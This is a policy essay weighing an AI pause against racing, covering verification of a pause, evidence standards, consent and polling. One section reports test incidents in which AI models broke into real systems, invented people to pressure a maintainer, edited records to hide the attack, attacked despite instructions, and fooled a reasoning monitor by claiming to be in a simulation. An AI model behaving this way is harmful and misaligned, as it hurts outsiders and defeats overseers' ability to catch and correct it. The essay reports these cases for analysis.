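| Restarting takes a month | Until month 14.8 |
| Both do equal safety research, and inspectors verify it | Until month 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never |
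| A race is as dangerous as in Gan's scenario | From month 6.1 to month 10.4 |

In the last case, the race is so dangerous at first that a country that caught its rival cheating would let the rival go ahead rather than join in. The country's threat to restart is therefore not credible until safety research has made a race less deadly.

Plan A's pause would last five years, much longer than any of these agreements. However, Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of inspections for illustration, without evidence about what governments would accept, so the exact months are no guide to a real treaty. The finding that a pause gets harder to police as chips accumulate is more reliable. It implies that a long pause would need either inspections that get faster over time or a limit on new chips. If computing power stopped growing, the catch-up time would stop shrinking in this model.

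Inspectors may also miss better algorithms, which are much easier to hide than data centres. Governments may refuse inspections that expose military secrets, a risk Gan leaves out.

### Does the argument create the race?

Opponents of racing say its supporters treat the rival's behaviour as fixed when their own behaviour helps determine it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than racers expect. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, makes a similar complaint about companies in *The Race to AGI*, accusing them of cutting corners for fear that the "wrong" people will build AGI first.

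This can reverse the result of the first example above. Racing carried a 15% risk, and restraint carried 28% because it left the rival with a 60% chance of finishing first. If the rival also slowed down in response, and its chance fell to 15%, restraint would carry a 14.5% risk, slightly less than racing.

Racers answer that a determined rival will not respond this way, and that the careful side will discover its mistake only after losing the lead. Public statements can't settle this. Smith reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis quickly endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but endorsing one requires little sacrifice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers that delay a release for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious competitors, and there is little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long run. Smith also thinks the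 Chinese government would have to become "properly scared" of AI, which suggests he does not expect it to follow an American example out of goodwill.

A short pause could test how rivals respond without giving up the lead. By Gan's figures, the United States could stop for three months, invite inspectors to confirm the pause, and still be ahead if China did not stop. The United States would then know more about China's intentions, but its smaller lead would leave less time for safety later, when the systems would be more dangerous.

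## Are hopes and fears about AI held to the same standard of evidence?

Each side of the debate accuses the other of treating a guess as a fact. Supporters of speed can say that disease kills millions of people every year, while extinction by AI is speculation. Advocates of caution can answer that nobody has ever cured ageing either, yet in Bostrom's simplest model everyone AI doesn't kill gets 1,400 years of life.

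The first complaint compares the wrong things. Disease and AI both already exist. The uncertain claims are that future AI will cure disease and that it will kill everyone, so applying the same standard of evidence means comparing those two claims.

### One premise behind both forecasts

Both forecasts assume that developers will build AI far more capable than today's. The "powerful AI" that Amodei expects to do a century of biology in a decade could order materials and direct experiments by itself. The same abilities would be useful to anyone who wanted to make a deadly virus, and to an AI with harmful aims. Jones calls the gains and dangers "correlated", because the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to threaten humanity's existence.

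People who doubt that such AI is coming should therefore lower both their hopes and their fears. Suppose someone has 40 years left to live and would have 80 if powerful AI went well, but such AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone. If AI never becomes that powerful, this person gets 40 years whatever anyone decides. With an 80% chance that AI does become that powerful, going ahead is worth

0.8 × (0.8 × 80) + 0.2 × 40 = 59.2 years

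which is 19.2 years more than going without. If the chance of powerful AI is only 20%, going ahead is worth 44.8 years, a gain of 4.8. The gain is a quarter as large, but the break-even risk is 1 − 40/80, or 50%, in both cases. Doubts about how capable AI will become make the decision less important without changing which option is better.

This break-even risk of 50% is the chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives, while people often quote the overall chance of catastrophe. Someone who puts the overall risk at 10% and the chance of powerful AI at 20% must believe that such AI would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, which is exactly the break-even risk, even though 10% looks well below it.

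### When doubt affects only one side

The symmetry fails if extinction and cures require different levels of capability. The table uses the same person and assumes that the rarer ability never occurs without the more common one.

| Chance AI becomes able to kill everyone | Chance AI becomes able to double remaining life | Break-even risk, if AI is able to kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
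| 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 80% | None: going ahead is better even if such AI is certain to kill everyone |

One reason to expect the third row is that an attacker has to break only one weak link, as Jones has pointed out, while a cure for ageing probably requires solving many problems in biology at once. Supporters of acceleration can reply that specialised AI already helps patients with no prospect of killing everyone, but those benefits are far smaller than 40 extra years of life.

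Each forecast also depends on more than AI's capability. For AI to kill everyone, either it would have to pursue harmful ends or someone would have to use it for them, and the defences would have to fail. For AI to end ageing, ageing has to be curable, researchers have to show that the treatment works, and the treatment has to reach people. Someone who fully expects powerful AI can still doubt one of these outcomes, but only for a reason specific to that outcome.

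Many arguments in public debate don't meet that condition. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI's risks between 2018 and 2026. Ten speakers who were optimistic about existential risk argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. If they are right, superintelligence won't cure ageing soon either. Others argued that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm people, because it is engineered rather than evolved. That argument is a reason to expect less danger, but not smaller benefits.

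Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, also gave reasons that apply only to the danger. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, and points out that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. On a separate episode, Yampolskiy replied, in effect, that extinction allows no second chance, so a history of recovering from mistakes is a poor guide. Yampolskiy also compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, since it would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. But this shows at most that nobody can guarantee safety, which is also true of surgery. An expected-value calculation requires an estimate of how likely failure is.

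Koçak and colleagues traced each disagreement between an optimist and a pessimist about existential risk to its roots. On average, 40% of these roots were disagreements about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. Facts would have accounted for 39% if disagreements had arisen in proportion to what the speakers talked about. Within each topic, the two sides relied on facts, forecasts and values in similar proportions, so on this evidence neither side argues from speculation alone. The study did not judge whether anyone's claims were true, though. Its optimists are people who consider the danger small or manageable, which is different from expecting a cure for ageing.

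### Five kinds of evidence

| Kind of evidence | AI will end ageing and most disease | AI will cause extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Vaccines and antibiotics have tamed many diseases, but no drug has halted ageing in people | People have wiped out many less capable species, but no technology has wiped out humanity |
| Trend | Cancer death rates are falling by about 2% a year, and AI is improving quickly | AI is improving quickly, and so is its ability to attack computer systems |
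| Experiment | Some drugs lengthen rats' lives, and one AI-designed lung drug did well in a small trial | AI models have attacked real people's systems during tests |
| Expert survey | Nearly all of a group of scientists who use ChatGPT expect faster discovery | AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk is 5% or 10% |
| Theory | More intelligence will find better tools for biology | A system smarter than people, with the wrong goals, could take control from them |

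Hopes and fears about AI rest on more similar evidence than either side tends to admit. There is good evidence that AI will improve medicine and that it will do some damage, but the evidence for extreme outcomes, good or bad, is mostly theoretical.

However, the missing precedents don't count equally. Nobody could find a precedent for human extinction, because nobody would be left to look, so the lack of one is weak evidence of safety. People have tried to halt ageing for centuries, and their failure is at least some evidence that it is hard. The surveys aren't equivalent either, because the AI researchers estimated the extreme outcome itself, while the scientists predicted faster discovery, which falls far short of an end to ageing.

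### Break-ins during tests

Most of the experiments on AI's harms are new. In 2026, several AI models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, which usually require a model to find hidden data by breaking into a practice network. Anthropic reported four such incidents. Its models were wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access. In the worst case, a model called Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

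In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after researchers re-ran parts of the worst incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified finishing its task.

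The *Incident Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 runs of one challenge, for which AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In 10 of the runs, models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

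In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this attack in a simulation. They edited the model's notes in up to 16 places to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With more edits, Mythos 5 more often agreed, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

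This behaviour is much more common on some tasks than on others. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 run in 23,500. In AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's task was very hard, and a mistake in some runs led the model to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But the model also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

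### From a break-in to extinction

These incidents support one step in the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Theorists have long warned that an AI could harm people as a by-product of pursuing an ordinary goal, without being told to and without malice. AISI says that deception of this kind had until recently been "largely theoretical". The incidents also show how oversight can fail. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did in the worst incident, because it treated the model's claims to be in a simulation as true. When researchers removed the reasoning from the monitor's input, it flagged about 50%.

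Other steps in the argument remain unsupported. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents. AISI's case was worse, since the model covered its tracks and one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents used. But the models were still trying to solve the challenge they had been given. The exercises involved attacking something, and some safeguards were off. AISI's staff were also able to stop the models, ending every run within an hour of the first alert.

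People were partly at fault. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes, but that nobody was properly monitoring the tests in any of them. This makes the incidents weaker evidence about AI's aims but hardly reduces the danger, because careless people may also run much more powerful systems.

A rough calculation shows how far such evidence should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thought the chance of extinction was 10%. Incidents like these might have a 90% chance of happening in a world heading for extinction, and a 60% chance in a world that isn't, since a safe transition could easily include early accidents. The person should then raise the estimate to

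(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = about 14%

The 90% and 60% are illustrative, but incidents would have to be very unlikely in safe worlds to justify a much larger change. By the same standard, an encouraging trial of a lung drug should make people more confident that AI will produce useful drugs, but only slightly more confident that it will end ageing.

Good evidence of AI safety is also harder to get than good evidence of a drug's effects, because a model, unlike a tumour, can recognise that it is in a trial. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models simulated challenges based on 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, so they may have behaved well only because they thought they were being tested.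 Test awareness can also make a model look less safe than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might be more careful with real people. In either case, a good test result from a model that recognises tests deserves less confidence than a good result from a drug trial.

### Does extinction need less proof because it is permanent?

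Advocates of caution also argue that extinction is irreversible, whereas a delayed cure still arrives. This argument doesn't depend on the strength of the evidence. The contrast is true for humanity as a whole, but someone who dies during a pause loses the cure as permanently as someone who dies in a catastrophe. An expected-value calculation already includes everything that each of them loses, so adding a penalty for extinction because it is permanent would count the same loss twice.

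The permanence of extinction does matter if people are likely to learn something by waiting, because they can still go ahead later but can't undo extinction. Jones cites a 2023 paper in which Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large costs and benefits if some of the costs are irreversible.

The same person has 40 years left without AI and would have 80 with it. Suppose the risk is either 10% or 90%, and each is equally likely. Going ahead now gives an expected 0.5 × 80 = 40 years, the same as going without AI. But if a year of research would reveal the true risk, people could go ahead at 10%, for an expected 72 years, and refuse at 90%, which leaves them with 40. The average is 56 years, a gain of 16. Deaths during the year of research would reduce the average person's remaining life by less than one year.

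The gain disappears if the answer wouldn't change the decision. If the risk were either 10% or 30%, going ahead would be worth 72 or 56 years, so people should do it in either case and the information would be worth nothing. (The year might still be worthwhile if researchers used it to reduce the risk.)

The gain also depends on how well researchers can tell a safe system from a dangerous one. In the first example, a test that gives the right answer three times in four is worth 8 years instead of 16, and a test that every AI passes is worth nothing. Waiting for information therefore justifies delay only if researchers can find measures of safety that a capable model can't fool.

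Some information about AI comes only from continuing to build it. If development had stopped in 2023, nobody could have observed the incidents of 2026, which supports Amodei's view that a pause then would have been premature. Researchers should learn much more from a pause that lets them keep studying the most capable existing models than from one that shuts those models down.

Waiting can also reveal more about the benefits. If ordinary medicine learned to slow ageing during a pause, so that the person in the example could expect 60 years without powerful AI, the break-even risk would fall from 50% to 25%. If every promising treatment failed, more people might conclude that they need superintelligence.

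### Forecasters with something to sell

Hopeful and fearful forecasts about AI both often come from people who gain if others believe them. Amodei acknowledged this in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he explained that he had said little about AI's benefits partly because AI companies that dwell on them can sound like propagandists. He also thought it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a financial expression for promoting one's own investments.

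Warnings can be good marketing too. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether Anthropic's first disclosure expressed a real worry or was a sales pitch. Chirag Mehta, an analyst at the firm, joked that Anthropic was boasting of three break-ins to show it was better than OpenAI. Authors and campaigners who warn of extinction also have books to sell and donations to raise, though far less money is involved.

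A company that sells AI gains most directly when people think AI is powerful. Exaggerating that power exaggerates the benefits and the dangers together, so the break-even risk doesn't change. Claims that change only the benefits or only the dangers, such as a company's promise that cures are close or its assurance that it is more careful than its rivals, deserve more suspicion.

Admissions that embarrass the speaker are more credible. AISI revealed that it had failed to monitor its own test properly. Anthropic first presented its incidents as closer to operational failures, then reported that its models had behaved badly and that its pre-release checks had given no warning. But Anthropic also cited the incidents as a reason for pacing, a policy its chief executive was promoting that month. AISI and Anthropic both arranged for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to examine the transcripts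 independently. Such outside checks are more useful than ignoring everyone with an interest, because most people who know enough to make these forecasts have an interest themselves.

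## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf?

Better evidence can show how large the risk from AI is, but not who has the right to accept it. A surgeon with an excellent record still needs the patient's permission to operate. Launching superintelligence would expose eight billion people to the risk, and hardly any of them have agreed to it.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks the passengers whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and any sensible passenger would say no. Unlike the driver, Sam Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives a new OpenAI model might endanger.

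The passengers' choice is easy because they would gain so little. If each has 40 years left, a 1% chance of death shortens their life expectancy by almost five months, and the jump saves five minutes. Disputes about AI are more like a case in which one passenger is having a heart attack and will die unless the taxi reaches the hospital five minutes sooner. That passenger wants the driver to jump, but the others may not, so asking the passengers no longer settles the matter.

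### Whose permission, and how?

In medicine, each patient can refuse treatment. Häggström doesn't think that rule can apply to a technology that affects everyone, because a single veto would stop any large project. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that anything weaker than an individual veto shouldn't count as informed consent, since individuals couldn't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand.

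In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He calls this informed consent, but by his own earlier argument a majority vote isn't informed consent, because the losing side hasn't agreed. A worldwide vote would also be hard to arrange because no institution holds worldwide elections. Votes in only the United States and China, where the leading developers are, would leave out nearly four fifths of humanity.

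Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's years of life but not what they want. If a pollster asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects they would respond with disbelief rather than an answer of 95%, 20% or even 1%. Many people also care about their descendants, which Bostrom's calculation leaves out. Bostrom notes that stated preferences can differ from interests, because people may misjudge what is good for them or give answers that sound respectable. But he also lists concern for future generations as a reason for the difference, and that concern is not a misjudgement.

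In the forum discussion of the paper, Bostrom answered a similar criticism by arguing that real governments mainly serve people alive now and care little even about living foreigners. He said they spend far more on amenities for today's citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change, and leave large debts to later generations. The critic replied that plans for nuclear waste cover hundreds of years, and that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. Bostrom is probably right about budgets, but the critic's example is more relevant to consent, because a voter can be unwilling to spend much on people in the year 2500 and still refuse to risk there being no one alive then.

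Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that people put each other at risk of death every day, by driving to work or passing on the flu. This is a good objection to requiring unanimous consent, but Häggström doesn't require it, and he accepts that some risks are too small to worry about. Everyone's driving combined kills about 1 in 8,500 Americans each year, and voters can change the traffic laws.

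A better reply is that delay lacks consent too. The people who would die waiting for treatments that AI would develop have not agreed to it, yet Häggström requires permission only for going ahead. If both options need a majority's permission, the number of people who favour each matters.

### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans seem to want AI to develop more slowly, but the size of the majority varies with the question. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* surveyed 1,509 US adults in July and August 2025. The survey told respondents that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on AI "that can outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations were in place. The pause was supported by 67% and opposed by 16%, while 17% were unsure. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two thirds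 of US adults favoured an immediate pause until there is proof of safety.

Support was lower in a poll that reminded people of AI's benefits. Public First surveyed Americans online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. Sputnik, a Russian state agency, reported in *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026) that 48% agreed with pausing more advanced AI because today's systems are advanced enough, while 31% wanted to continue because AI can bring benefits. To make AI safer, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries, while 37% would take risks to keep the lead. The Express Tribune reported in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) that about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

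By Häggström's standard, developers don't have permission to go ahead. Even if everyone who chose neither answer joined the 31%, the total would be only 52%, which is hardly a solid majority. But the pause doesn't have a majority in that poll either, so the outcome depends on which option counts as the default, and at present that is to keep building.

Few people seem to want AI to stop for good. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not end it, and were optimistic about scientific advances. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June and found that they preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. Most of the questions were forced choices that set each option against the strongest objection to it.

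None of these questions asked people whether they would accept a stated risk of extinction in exchange for a much longer life, so Häggström's prediction that they would reject even a 1% risk is untested. Some people would accept more. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson set his own limit at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers, and proposed calling such a limit a person's "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying the limit to each new model separately, because the risks add up. Consent to one release also can't count as consent to the next.

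The public may also find the benefits less appealing than advocates of speed assume. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 US adults in February and March, and 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) discusses a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans, who did not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia attractive. Teslo argued earlier, in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, that people fear losing their sense of purpose and control of their lives, which a cure would not restore. If so, measuring the benefits in years of life overstates how much risk people would accept.

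All these polls are American, and Americans are about 4% of the people whose consent Häggström wants.

### The old, the sick and the poor

People also differ in how much they gain from speed. The old and the sick may not live to see a later launch, and the poor have less to lose if an early one fails, whereas people who are young and secure can wait.

Suppose nine people in ten are young, with a 0.2% chance of dying each year, and one in ten is old, with a 5% chance. If successful AI would end all deaths, a year's delay benefits a young person if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.2 percentage points, but benefits an old person only if it cuts the risk by more than about 5 points.

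| How to decide | Fall in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Count everyone equally | 0.68 points |
| Count the old three times as much | 1.4 points |
| Count only the young | 0.2 points |
| Hold a vote in which everyone follows their own interest | 0.2 points |

If a year's pause cut the risk by 0.4 percentage points, young people would vote for it and win, even though it would cause more deaths than it prevented. Majority consent therefore gives little protection to the people with the least time left to live.

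Giving more weight to the old is one form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the worse off have less to lose and more to gain, and those who are old or ill are less likely to be alive when the odds improve.

For the poor, the argument depends on who receives AI's benefits. Suppose that a comfortable person and a poor person each have 40 years left, and that the poor person's years are half as good. If successful AI would give each of them 60 years, all twice as good as the comfortable person's years now, the break-even risk is 67% for the comfortable person and 1 − (40 × 0.5)/(60 × 2), or 83%, for the poor person. But if AI gave the poor person only five more years and made each year a fifth better, their break-even risk would be 1 − (40 × 0.5)/(45 × 0.6), or 26%.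 Bostrom sets aside most questions about how countries and people would share the gains.

He considers whether people in poor countries have more time to wait because they are younger on average. He finds that they have less, because their shorter life expectancy outweighs their youth, leaving the average person there with fewer remaining years than the average person in a rich country.

It is less obvious that the old are worse off than the young, since they have already had more life. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 from a genetic disease, and a single dose of a treatment that would let either live to 50. He doubts that the child has a stronger claim merely from having lived less so far, and thinks it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. By that measure, the old in rich countries count as worse off, because today's children can expect to benefit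 from decades of medical progress that will come too late for today's 80-year-olds. This again favours an earlier launch. In poor countries, where many children die young, he finds the answer unclear.

The opposing view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", is that about seventy years make a full life. On this view, dying before seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond it makes nobody much better off. An early launch would then risk young people's first seventy years to gain later years of little value. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would be significantly later if this view is right.

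Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks extra years seem unappealing only when people picture them with illness, loneliness and decline, which successful AI could remove. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that late years are already valuable to the people living them. It doesn't answer the "fair innings" argument that an 85-year-old may badly want more life and still have a weaker claim to it than a child. Bostrom mentions this argument about fairness in a footnote but doesn't try to refute it.

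People don't always want what their own interests would suggest. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In June 2026, The Atlantic published her article *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, which she wrote at 35, a few weeks after surgeons removed her ovaries. She says this would be "a fabulous time" in her life for superintelligent AI to cure cancer, but she finds herself hoping for delays.

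Part of Pierson's reason is that she doubts faster AI would save her, since trials would still be slow and researchers have not made full use of the AI they already have, so on her view she loses little by waiting. She also thinks institutions are unprepared for AI's wider effects. AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026) summarises her conclusion that she would personally wait longer for medical gains if that gave society more time to deal with AI's effects on work, inequality, surveillance and war. Pierson can accept the risk of waiting for herself, as any patient can, but a pause would also bind another woman with the same mutation who might choose differently.

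### Harming people and failing to help them

A failed launch would kill people, while a delay would fail to save them. Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. If that distinction applies here, deaths caused by a failed launch should count for more than deaths a delay fails to prevent.

Two forum users responding to Bostrom's paper disagreed about whether blocking a cure harms the people it would have saved. One said that anyone who blocks a cancer cure harms the patients who then die. The other replied that people sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before they would have found the cure, or an agency that turned down the grant. The first user compared a legal pause to holding a gun to a surgeon's head, because it stops research by force. The second answered that the use of force doesn't determine who is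 harmed. In this user's view, a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient without using force, while someone who forces a scientist to retire wrongs the scientist but not the people the scientist might have cured.

The second user later conceded that a person who dies is harmed, but attributed the harm to the disease. On that view, a policy that harms people would need a stronger justification than one that fails to help them.

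The main difference between the surgeon and the scientist is that a patient on the operating table has a claim on the surgeon, while nobody has a claim on a treatment that a scientist has yet to discover. By this reasoning, neither an AI company that chooses to slow down nor a government that declines to subsidise faster AI wrongs future patients.

A ban is harder to defend in this way. Most people would blame someone who stopped a bystander from throwing a rope to a drowning swimmer for the swimmer's death, even if the bystander owed the swimmer nothing. They might change their minds if throwing the rope could capsize a boat full of passengers. Whether a ban on risky AI wrongs the sick therefore depends on how much developing that AI endangers everyone else. The user who compared a pause to a gun partly agreed, granting that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

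An expected-value calculation can include the distinction by giving extra weight to deaths that AI causes. If a death caused by AI counts ten times as much as one that AI would have prevented, the cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay falls from 0.76 points to 0.076. Someone who thinks a ban also harms people should use 0.76 for a ban, but could still use 0.076 for a voluntary slowdown.

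Extra weight doesn't fully account for consent, though. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, however good the odds. But that patient can leave the hospital, whereas nobody can opt out of a launch or a global pause. Whichever one governments choose, some people will face a risk they refused.
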